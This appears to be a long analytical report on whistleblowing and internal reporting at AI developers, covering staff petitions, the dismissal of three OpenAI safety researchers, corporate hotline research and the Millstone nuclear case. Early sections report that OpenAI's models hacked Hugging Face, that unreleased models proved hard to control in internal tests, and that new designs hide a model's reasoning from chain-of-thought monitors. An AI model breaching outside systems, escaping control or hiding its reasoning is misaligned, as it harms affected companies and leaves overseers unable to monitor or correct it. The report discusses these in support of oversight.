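On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, staff across the industry published a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reported signatures from nearly a dozen companies. Gameblog's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,319.

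Management largely agreed with the petition. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman did not sign, but he said in an interview that AI development might have to slow down. The signatories did not accuse any company of breaking its safety framework, so a compliance team would have had nothing to investigate.

In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, staff at several developers urged their executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. "It's what we've all been saying", an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Irish Times. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That made a slowdown depend on other companies, and the developers feared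 that agreeing to one could break antitrust law.

That month Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Members of such a group can combine observations that mean little separately, and a complaint from 30 people doesn't point to any one of them. But staff who discuss a suspected breach in a chat with people from other companies may reveal confidential information before anyone has made a report.

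The objections were more specific by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

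OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company said in its reply whether any of the employees had made a formal report.

Most of these objections are disagreements about what the companies should do next, but the claim about control may give an employee a breach to report if the developer's framework requires it to contain a model during internal use and it cannot do so. A covered employee in California could also report a catastrophic danger through the anonymous process that SB 53 requires. The company would then have to keep her informed and tell its directors, which it does not have to do when an employee talks to a journalist. Outsiders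 would not normally hear about an anonymous report, so some of the sources may already have made one.

### Two employees email the executives

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints a New York Times account based partly on those messages. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

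This is one of the better-documented concerns because Times reporters saw the emails, though the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. It is harder to tell whether closer monitoring would have prevented the breach, or whether the Preparedness Framework required such monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. The article doesn't say whether the two employees also went to Compliance or the Integrity Line.

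A formal report might not have helped them much. When Compliance reviews a safety concern, it asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Senior executives had made this decision, and the emails had told them about the problem. Compliance could have closed the case without anyone examining whether the monitoring was adequate. To get a different result, Compliance would have had to escalate the concern to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members could overrule the executives.

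Outside security researchers had similar trouble with OpenAI's formal reporting process. One team used the company's official programme for security flaws to report one that exposed users' private chats, but the report stalled. It reached the right engineers only after a team member contacted friends at OpenAI and the head of information security, and OpenAI then fixed the flaw. That programme is separate from the Integrity Line, but staff who know that personal contacts get a faster response have little reason to use a formal channel.

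### The work of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team. The researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to conduct an independent inquiry.

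Balesni and Korbak had long been interested in chain-of-thought monitoring. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, the two men led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. Wang was among its co-authors. In 2026, they worried that models with new designs would do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody could read it.

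The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It describes several concerns that the three raised before their dismissal:

- Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal that developers should agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. By his account, he discussed it with a member of the board and a senior executive.
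- Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access to investigate the breach. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from OpenAI's intellectual property, and the company agreed to a limited inquiry.
- Wang thought that AI development was moving too fast, and she signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow it down.

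None of these concerns, as described, alleges a breach of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's policy still invites staff to raise them.

### From a news story to three dismissals

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had written his own proposal against less readable designs, and METR later contracted him to help analyse the logs from the Hugging Face breach.

| Date | Event | Basis |
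|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | Balesni posts Greenblatt's proposal in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members include Pachocki | The Journal's report |
| Summer 2026 | Korbak communicates with Greenblatt about METR's inquiry through OpenAI's internal chat and the messaging app Signal | Korbak's account |
| By August | Balesni helps write the similar proposal inside OpenAI, and sends Greenblatt a version without company secrets | Balesni's account; he says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it |
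| 1 September | The Information reports that OpenAI's new model, Astra, uses a technique that reveals less of its reasoning | Published; Pachocki calls the reporting "confused" |
| September | OpenAI investigates the leak, questions the three "among others", and asks the three to unlock their personal phones | The Journal's report |
| About a week later | OpenAI dismisses the three in simultaneous meetings at 2 pm | Both sides confirm the dismissals |
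| 1 October | The Journal breaks the news, and OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information | Published |
| 7 October | An OpenAI research leader tells staff in a memo that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns | OpenAI gave the memo to reporters |
| 8 October | The three publish an open letter | Published |
| 9 October | OpenAI publicly defends its decision | Published |

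The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. They may have happened slightly earlier, because OpenAI had already told its staff about them by that day.

The company had reasons to worry about leaks. According to The Free Press Journal, someone had been arrested weeks earlier over the alleged bugging of sensitive meetings at OpenAI. A design that makes a model more capable would also be valuable to competitors.

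### The reasons that each side gives

The three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons and put none in writing. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said wrong or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

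Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. Investigators had told him that Greenblatt was the suspected leaker. Balesni and Korbak also say that OpenAI's leaders cited the pair's use of disappearing Signal messages. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three former employees deny sharing any outside OpenAI.

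Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, reported in Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Her phone showed the executive's messages alongside her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong.

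In their letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, the three said they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had spoken to outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, to honour its promise to host outside assessors, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the safety field.

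OpenAI said it agreed about monitoring and outside assessors but stood by the dismissals. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond the contents of the letter. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said that using Signal, which it had not approved, was not the sole reason for the dismissals. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and has not published its evidence.

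Wiblin argues that the reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same moment. The timing is weak evidence for this, since investigators who suspect a leak would avoid giving one suspect time to warn another, and a search of three people's messages could easily turn up three different violations. The vagueness of the reasons is more troubling, particularly for Korbak, who says he cannot tell which conversation OpenAI objected to. But outsiders have only the dismissed people's accounts of what OpenAI said in those meetings.

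Balesni himself raised a third possibility. He wrote that part of him wished it had just been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Investigators could have mistaken permitted conversations for leaks, in which case OpenAI would have been wrong to dismiss the three but would not have been retaliating.

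### Which acts OpenAI's policy covers

Under OpenAI's policy of January 2026, Balesni's posts and meetings about hidden reasoning counted as internal concerns. Korbak's objection about METR's access also counted as one if he reasonably believed that a weak inquiry could leave a danger undiscovered. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, so both men were protected from retaliation for raising them without having used the Integrity Line.

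None of the three is known to have reported a concern to a regulator or another authority before the dismissals. The letter Wang signed called for government action, but publicly supporting a policy is different from reporting a concern about OpenAI to an authority.

Korbak's contact with METR was neither an external report, because METR is a private organisation, nor an internal one, because METR isn't among the recipients to whom OpenAI directs internal reports. OpenAI had engaged METR to investigate, so Korbak was doing assigned work when he gave METR's staff information. His protection therefore depended mostly on what OpenAI had authorised him to share and how. The three say that OpenAI was developing its internal procedures during the investigation, which would have made those limits hard to know.

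He could still make two arguments under the policy. First, it protects people who take part in an investigation, although OpenAI probably meant investigations of misconduct reports, not outside inquiries into its models. Second, it forbids adverse action meant to discourage staff from raising concerns. Dismissing him to stop others from telling METR about problems would arguably break this rule, even though the policy does not list METR as a recipient.

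Greenblatt's several roles complicate the question further. He was a METR contractor when Korbak discussed the logs with him, and an outside researcher when Balesni sent him the proposal. Balesni says OpenAI had cleared him to consult Greenblatt. If either man had described Astra's design to Greenblatt, that could have been a leak. All three conversations could have taken place on the same app in the same week.

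Raising a concern doesn't excuse a separate violation. OpenAI lists using unapproved communication channels and mishandling restricted data as misconduct, so it could discipline someone for using Signal even if no secret had leaked. Korbak answers that disappearing messages are basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Even if that is true, OpenAI may have forbidden them for company business.

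### Leak enforcement or retaliation

A dismissal for leaking is especially hard to tell from retaliation when the leak and the concern have the same subject. The Information's story was about a design that hides reasoning. The employees most worried about such designs would know about them and discuss them, including with outside experts. An honest investigator would put those employees near the top of the list of suspects, and so would an executive looking for an excuse to remove them. OpenAI's dismissal of three outspoken critics of hidden reasoning is therefore roughly what one would expect from either an honest investigation or retaliation.

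It is more useful to ask whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who had done the same things but had never raised a concern. Its treatment of the other employees it questioned about the leak could help answer this. In a hypothetical case, 20 employees had used unapproved apps to talk to outside researchers, and five of them had raised safety concerns. If OpenAI dismissed three of the five and none of the other 15, the concerns probably mattered, since choosing three people at random would produce that result less than 1 per cent of the time. If it also dismissed nine of the 15, it would have treated both groups alike, dismissing 60 per cent of each.

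Even this comparison could mislead, because people who raise safety concerns may also talk to outside experts more often or about more sensitive subjects. A fair comparison would be with colleagues who have similar outside contacts, and only OpenAI has the records to make it.

OpenAI's case would be much stronger if it had told staff in writing before the summer not to use Signal with METR than if it wrote the rule afterwards. An investigator should ask whether anyone who had argued with Korbak about METR's access helped decide to dismiss him. The board member and the executive with whom Balesni discussed his proposal could say whether they knew about his outside contacts and approved of them. An email giving him permission to consult Greenblatt would support his account, though it would not show what he went on to say.

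The messages would be the best evidence of whether there was a leak, but some were set to disappear and no longer exist. The lost messages might have shown either that an employee leaked information or that no one did. Companies and staff would both benefit from a secure system for talking to auditors that keeps a copy of each conversation, so that either side can later show what an employee disclosed.

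Some of the public evidence favours OpenAI. The three had raised concerns for months without any reported punishment, and the investigation began only after the news story. Other OpenAI staff had been at least as outspoken. Leo Gao, an engineer, warned publicly of a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion, and Julie Steele, a safety researcher, said in September that AI companies needed to slow down. Neither is reported to have lost a job over it. But Gao and Steele had expressed general views in public, whereas OpenAI reportedly told Korbak and Balesni that the problem was their contact with outside safety groups. OpenAI could therefore have tolerated public warnings while still wanting fewer of its researchers to talk to auditors.

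### How a justified dismissal can deter reports

Even if OpenAI had clear proof that all three leaked secrets, their colleagues would not have seen it. They would know only that three people who worked closely with outside experts had lost their jobs for unspecified breaches. If the news led the engineer with $2.5 million of unvested equity to raise her estimate of the chance of dismissal from 5 to 10 per cent, her expected loss from reporting would double to $250,000. That estimate could fall because of OpenAI's evidence only if she saw the evidence or trusted someone who had.

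Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but the fear he describes is plausible. Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on". That would weaken the outside assessments OpenAI has promised, since assessors rely partly on what staff tell them.

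The phone checks could also discourage employees from using the Integrity Line. An employee might file an anonymous report from her own phone to avoid the company's logs. If security staff later ask her to unlock that phone during an unrelated leak inquiry, they might find a photograph of test records or the hotline's address in her browser. OpenAI could protect anonymous reporters by telling investigators to ignore any trace of an internal report and to keep it out of the case file.

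OpenAI has legitimate reasons to say little. Details of a leak could confirm the secret, and the three have some interest in privacy even though they have spoken publicly. But OpenAI could let an outside lawyer examine the evidence and publish a short opinion on whether the violations were real and whether the company had treated similar cases alike. It could also tell staff exactly what they may discuss with an assessor and on which systems. Employees who know that the offence was describing a model's design over an unapproved app can avoid doing that, rather than avoiding auditors altogether, which is the safest course if they know only that there was a "breach of trust".

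### Congress, assessors and the limits of access

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, accused OpenAI of firing whistleblowers after the first reports and said he would send it a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams. It is unclear whether he did. After the November report on unreleased models, he said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. None of the three people dismissed appears to have sued OpenAI.

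The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. On 9 October, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Later that month it disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research staff had assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The pilot suggests that OpenAI had not abandoned outside assessment, but its staff still needed to know what they could safely tell an assessor, and Korbak has called for clear rules on this.

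Anthropic has made its rules more explicit. Its October agreement gives METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, and Anthropic told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories. These include model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. An Anthropic engineer can therefore tell METR about a skipped test with much less fear of breaking a confidentiality rule. But if she thinks, as Balesni did, that a new design will hide the model's reasoning, she may have to keep the details inside the company.

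## What research on corporate hotlines has found

Companies in other industries have run hotlines for decades, and researchers have studied far more of their reports than have ever become public at AI developers. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to give staff a confidential, anonymous way to report questionable accounting. Tips uncover more than twice as much fraud as audits do, and companies whose staff report more tend to face fewer lawsuits. But a hotline can exist for years without anyone acting on the reports it receives, and some of the findings are hard to apply to a safety framework.

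### Who detects fraud first

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Tips exposed 43 per cent of these frauds, internal auditors 15 per cent, management reviews 13 per cent, and external auditors no more than 3 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24 per cent of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55).

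*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) cites a 2010 study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which found that employees detected and reported corporate misconduct more often than auditors, analysts or journalists did.

When people told someone in the organisation instead of using a hotline or other formal channel, they most often went first to their direct supervisor (32 per cent of cases). A company therefore needs to train its managers to recognise reports and pass them on, even if it has a good web form.

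In ACFE's survey, organisations with a formal channel had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud and took 11 months to detect it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because losses were lower and detection was faster with every one of the 18 controls ACFE examined, including a code of conduct, which can't detect anything by itself. Companies that have a code of conduct probably do many other things well, and the same is likely true of companies with hotlines. The survey also includes only discovered frauds, so it can't show what share of all fraud a tip would expose.

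### Why more reports went with fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, whose software ran Anthropic's hotline in 2025. The researchers could not see names or the text of the reports. They compared how actively companies used their systems, measured partly by the number of reports, with what happened to the companies afterwards. This comparison is relevant to directors, who might reasonably worry that a rise in internal reports means their company is getting worse.

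The two professors summarised an early version of the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They measured differences in use in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely companies vary. A company whose use was one standard deviation higher had:

- 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year, and 6.9 per cent fewer over three years;
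- 8.9 per cent less in total settlements in the following year, and 20.4 per cent less over three years.

For a company that would otherwise have had 50 pending lawsuits, the first figure means about two fewer.

Their explanation is that every large company has problems, and the number of reports mostly reflects how many of those problems managers hear about. If an employee reports harassment and the company deals with it, she has less reason to sue later. More reports could also have reflected more wrongdoing, which would have led to more lawsuits. Lawsuits fell instead, so the benefit of hearing about problems early seems to have outweighed that effect.

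The study's design can't prove that reports prevented the lawsuits, because companies were not randomly assigned to receive more or fewer reports. The heaviest users were also older and more profitable, and companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. Good managers might both encourage staff to report and treat them fairly, in which case their companies would have more reports and fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but good management is much harder to measure. A stronger test would promote the hotline in randomly chosen offices and compare their later disputes with those in the other offices.

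Fewer lawsuits also don't necessarily mean less misconduct. A company might respond to reports by quietly paying people before they sue, while leaving the manager who harassed them in place.

Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018) says that more internal reports went with fewer complaints to outside regulators. In their own summary, the professors who did the research say only that they found no evidence that more internal reports went with more of these complaints. The article's writer disclosed that NAVEX paid him to produce a separate paper on the research. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it benefits when customers believe that more reports are a good sign.

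### What happened when a researcher tested the hotlines

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, contacted corporate hotlines to test whether they worked. Over two months, he wrote to the web or email hotlines of a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized listed American companies. Each company was to receive four questions, apparently from an employee, about a possible bribe, a possible manipulation of the accounts, harassment and discrimination. He also called the telephone lines and followed the web links to see whether someone making a report could get through. An early version of the study, Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, describes the method in detail.

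One-fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle on their phone, web or email channel. Soltes found 12 kinds, including these:

- A link to the hotline in the code of conduct led to the company's home page.
- An employee who answered the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number. She then used caller identification to ring back and offer to take an "anonymous" report.
- An "anonymous" email line accepted messages only from the company's own email accounts.
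- Four email hotlines returned messages as undeliverable.

Once a question got through, most companies dealt with it quickly. About 10 per cent did not respond within the two weeks Soltes allowed. He concluded that critics who think companies routinely ignore their hotlines are exaggerating.

Companies with stronger predicted financial controls were more likely to have a broken channel. Soltes suggests that their staff may need the hotline less. If so, fewer people would notice that it had stopped working.

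The test has limits. Soltes chose larger companies, which probably have better hotlines than small ones. He asked about things that might happen, partly to avoid causing a costly investigation, and he didn't answer companies' requests for more details. He therefore measured whether companies replied, but not whether they would have investigated a real allegation properly.

The replies also show that the response to a report depends heavily on who reads it. In the bribery question, a city councillor wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school, and might later vote on planning decisions that affected the company. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer without asking for further details, 52 per cent allowed it and 47 per cent said no. In the accounting question, an employee asked about holding back invoices. Some companies treated this as possible financial fraud, while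 others thought it was ordinary cash management.

### Anonymous and named reports

NAVEX publishes yearly figures from its customers' systems. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The figures below are medians across organisations.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.57 | 1.65 |
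| Share of reports that were anonymous | 54% | 55% |
| Share of allegations substantiated, in whole or in part | 46% | 44% |
| Days to close a case | 21 | 28 |
| Share of anonymous reporters who returned to the system | 26% | 31% |

Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, gives a similar figure for anonymity, at 56 per cent of cases.

Companies substantiated half of the named reports but only about a third of the anonymous ones. Some of the difference may arise because people make careless accusations when they can hide their names. But at the typical organisation, about seven in ten anonymous reporters also never returned to the system, where investigators could have asked them for more evidence.

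Named and anonymous reporters also tend to report different things. Of the reports about imminent threats, 7 per cent were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 83 per cent of all reports in that category, named and anonymous. Of the reports about discrimination, 40 per cent were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 32 per cent of the whole category. A threat often leaves witnesses or a message, whereas a finding of discrimination usually depends on a manager's motives. A fair comparison of substantiation rates would compare named and anonymous reports on the same subject.

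In Soltes' sample, 13 per cent of companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, typically by encouraging people to identify themselves. Companies with weaker predicted financial controls were more likely to do this. They may have wanted reports that they could investigate quickly, or preferred not to hear about problems. Either way, the people with the most to lose from being identified were probably the least likely to report.

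### Retaliation, and the hotline at Wells Fargo

In 2025 NAVEX's customers substantiated 16 per cent of retaliation complaints, compared with a median of 44 per cent for allegations in general. Some of the retaliation complaints will have been mistaken, but the employers were also judging their own managers, so the low rate isn't a measure of how often retaliation happens.

The hotline at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, is a well-known failure. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's staff opened accounts that customers had not requested. The hotline received many reports of this, but according to Soltes, who cites the bank's own 2017 account of events, officers did nothing to follow them up or stop the practice.

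Some Wells Fargo employees said they had lost their jobs for reporting suspected misconduct. In April 2017, the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to reinstate a former manager and pay him about $5.4 million. He had been dismissed after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics hotline. Wells Fargo disagreed with the findings and said it would seek a full hearing.

A survey of the bank's controls would have found the hotline that regulators ask for, and a count of reports would have shown that staff used it. But the number of reports can only be a good sign if somebody acts on them. The managers who should have acted were also responsible for a business that depended on the sales. Similarly, an AI executive who receives a report about a skipped test may also be responsible for the launch.

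A company can fail in the same way without anyone wanting to hide the problem. A forensic audit manager at ADT, a home security company, wrote that nobody there had adequately investigated hotline reports before 2014. Soltes quotes his account of one theft that prompted more than seven calls over two years and cost the company more than $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

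Weak punishment can also undermine a hotline. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which it presents as the usual practice. The paper warns that a reporting system might make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

### What a developer of 3,000 people should expect

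At the median rate of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a developer with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 reports a year. The table divides these by subject, using the mix across all of NAVEX's customers.

| Subject | Share of all reports | Expected reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace conduct, such as harassment and discrimination | 47.8% | 24 |
| Business integrity, such as conflicts of interest and data privacy | 34.5% | 17 |
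| Environment, health and safety | 7.2% | 4 |
| Misuse of company assets | 3.8% | 2 |
| Accounting and auditing | 2.3% | 1 |
| Other | 4.4% | 2 |

About 27 of the 50 reports would be anonymous. If every report led to a finding and a third of the anonymous ones proved correct, a developer that ignored anonymous reports would miss about nine real problems a year.

None of NAVEX's 24 detailed subjects covers breaches of an AI safety framework. The nearest, product quality and safety (part of business integrity), accounts for 0.69 per cent of all reports. At that rate, the developer would receive 0.34 such reports a year, or about one every three years. It would also receive 0.6 retaliation complaints a year, but because only 16 per cent of these are substantiated, it would confirm about one every ten years.

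These are rough estimates. The middle half of organisations received between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees, which would mean 21 to 131 reports at this developer. The rate also depends on which reports a company counts. Organisations that recorded only web and telephone reports had a median of 1.06 per 100 employees, while those that also recorded emails and conversations with managers had a median of 2.36. NAVEX leaves out organisations of any size that received fewer than ten reports in the year, so the median for all companies is probably lower.

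An AI developer might receive more reports of framework breaches than the estimate suggests, because safety is central to its work and it may specifically invite them. It might also receive fewer, because only a few people can see a given breach and they often settle problems in chat.

If such reports arrive independently at an average of 0.34 a year, the chance of a year without any is about 71 per cent (e^(−0.34)). Even at three times that rate, more than a third of years would have none. The developer should therefore normally expect a year without reports, whether or not it follows its framework.

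A second calculation shows how little an outsider can learn from a year without reports. Suppose the outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that the developer followed its framework all year, in which case nobody reported a breach, or that it committed three breaches that staff noticed. If each breach had a one in ten chance of leading to a formal report, the chance that none did is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. A year without reports would then raise the probability that the developer complied from 50 per cent to only 58 per cent (1 ÷ 1.73).

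If staff formally reported half of the breaches they noticed, the chance of no report after three breaches would fall to 12.5 per cent. The same year without reports would then raise the probability of compliance to 89 per cent. The outsider therefore also needs the figures on staff awareness and trust that campaigners want AI developers to publish.

Some executives mistakenly treat a lack of reports as a success. In *Research*, an article on NAVEX's website, Stubben and Welch say compliance officers told them that many leadership teams aimed for zero reports. The two professors point out that a company can easily get zero reports by not telling employees about the system or by making them uncomfortable using it.

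### Which findings apply to AI developers

Soltes' findings on broken channels apply almost directly to AI safety reports, since a dead link blocks a report about a missing biological test just as it blocks one about a bribe. The risk may be greater at an AI developer with a separate line for framework breaches, because if staff use that line once every three years, it could be broken for most of that time before anyone notices. The company could send a test question through each channel every quarter and record whether the right person received it and how long the answer took. This would cost very little, and the company could publish the results without revealing anything about a real reporter.

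The fraud figures also support relying on staff, but AI developers have fewer alternatives if staff stay silent. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips in the ACFE survey, but they notice wrong invoices and missing payments, not skipped tests. Fraud also tends to leave a gap in the accounts that an auditor may eventually find, while a skipped test leaves a gap only if the company keeps a list of the tests it should have run.

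Second-hand reports could be especially useful because there are so few direct witnesses. An engineer may hear from a colleague that a team launched a model without testing it, as Kokotajlo heard about Microsoft's test in India. Welch writes in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* that second-hand reports have proved more valuable and credible than people used to think. His data come from ordinary companies, but a second-hand report about a test should be easy to check if the company has kept its logs.

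The finding about lawsuits is much harder to apply. Nearly half of the reports in NAVEX's latest figures concern workplace conduct, where an employee whose complaint isn't resolved may be able to sue, so a manager who solves the problem early saves the company money. A skipped safety test usually harms nobody at first, so no one has a reason to sue, and the company may save money by leaving the test undone. Recording the breach could also expose the company to a fine in California. To repeat the study at AI developers, researchers would need to measure a different outcome, such as how many required tests were late or missing the following year.

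The benchmark for substantiated reports is also a poor target for a safety framework. Someone who investigates a false expense claim applies an established and fairly clear rule, whereas a developer writes its own framework, decides what the words mean and can change them later. If the framework requires a new test whenever a model is "materially more capable", two honest experts might disagree about whether a 4 per cent improvement counts. A developer could lower its substantiation rate by always choosing the interpretation under which it complied.

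Hotline staff already disagree about more familiar rules, as the answers about the car park and the invoices showed. An AI developer could reduce the problem by writing down each interpretation, the reasons for it and who made it. Suppose it ruled in March that a 4 per cent improvement was too small to require a new test. If it disciplined an unpopular team in June for skipping a test after a 3 per cent improvement, the team could point to the earlier decision. A reviewer could also check whether interpretations became more lenient before launches.

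## Employee concerns programs in the nuclear industry: the Millstone case

Workers at nuclear plants, like engineers at AI developers, often report technical faults that few people can judge and that may harm nobody for years. Many plants have an employee concerns program, a unit where workers can raise safety concerns outside their line of management. Workers can also go directly to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants and can keep them shut. At Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, the program failed for years. The company that ran the plant rebuilt the program only after the NRC made this a condition of restarting the reactors.

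### How a concerns program handles a report

A worker who finds a fault normally tells a supervisor or enters it in the corrective action program, the plant's system for recording problems and tracking repairs. The concerns program is for people who have tried this without success or are afraid to try. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, described the three steps of Millstone's rebuilt program:

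1. At intake, a trained interviewer writes the concern down, and the worker confirms that the account is accurate. Staff try to settle the matter informally or through mediation, and keep the worker's name confidential even if the worker hasn't asked them to.
2. At triage, staff classify any concern they can't settle immediately and recommend a plan to the program's director.
3. An investigator then decides whether the concern is substantiated, and keeps in touch with the worker during and after the investigation.

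The program called a case "resolved" when it had approved a corrective action, and "closed" only when the action was complete. An AI developer could apply the same rule to a report of a missing test and keep the case open until someone ran the test.

Workers can take a concern to the NRC at any time without first using the program, and federal rules forbid their employer to retaliate. The NRC calls the reports it receives allegations. It can also inspect the company's case files, so it can compare what workers tell their employer with what they tell the NRC.

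### What the NRC means by a safety-conscious work environment

In its policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (May 1996), the NRC said it expects companies to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with both their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. In such an environment, managers also review concerns promptly, rank them by their importance for safety, resolve them and tell the person who raised them what happened. In later guidance, the NRC (2005) added that employees' willingness to speak also depends on whether senior managers can detect and prevent retaliation.

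The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 defines a chilling effect as an event or decision making people think that the company is discouraging safety concerns. If the effect reaches several people or a whole group, the NRC calls the work environment chilled. The NRC can find that an environment is chilled without proving that a manager punished anyone, because it is enough that workers perceive a threat.

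NRC inspectors judge a plant by interviewing staff, reading case files and watching how managers respond to problems. They also count allegations from current and former workers, contractors and anonymous sources, because a high number may mean people don't trust the company's own channels. The NRC uses these counts to choose which plants to examine more closely.

### What went wrong at Millstone

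Since the late 1980s, workers at Millstone had sent the NRC many allegations of unsafe operations and harassment of people who raised concerns. The best-known complaint came from George Galatis, an engineer who objected to the practice of moving Unit 1's entire core of hot fuel into a storage pool during refuelling. In autumn 1995, NRC investigators identified potential violations in the unit's refuelling practices and its operation of the pool's cooling system.

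An NRC team then reviewed ten years of complaints. The NRC had received an average of 42 allegations a year, which the team took as a sign that the company's own program wasn't working. The team also found repeated discrimination against workers who raised concerns. Employees believed that the managers responsible had escaped proper discipline.

The operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, had already heard most of this from its own reviewers. An internal group reported a lack of respect and trust between workers and managers in August 1991, and a contractor found in May 1995 that much of the old culture remained. In January 1996, another internal review concluded that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns, and that executives had never properly supported the concerns program, which had only three or four full-time staff.

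| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November 1995 | Northeast shuts Unit 1 for planned refuelling |
| 20 February 1996 | It shuts Unit 2 because debris could block valves in an emergency cooling system |
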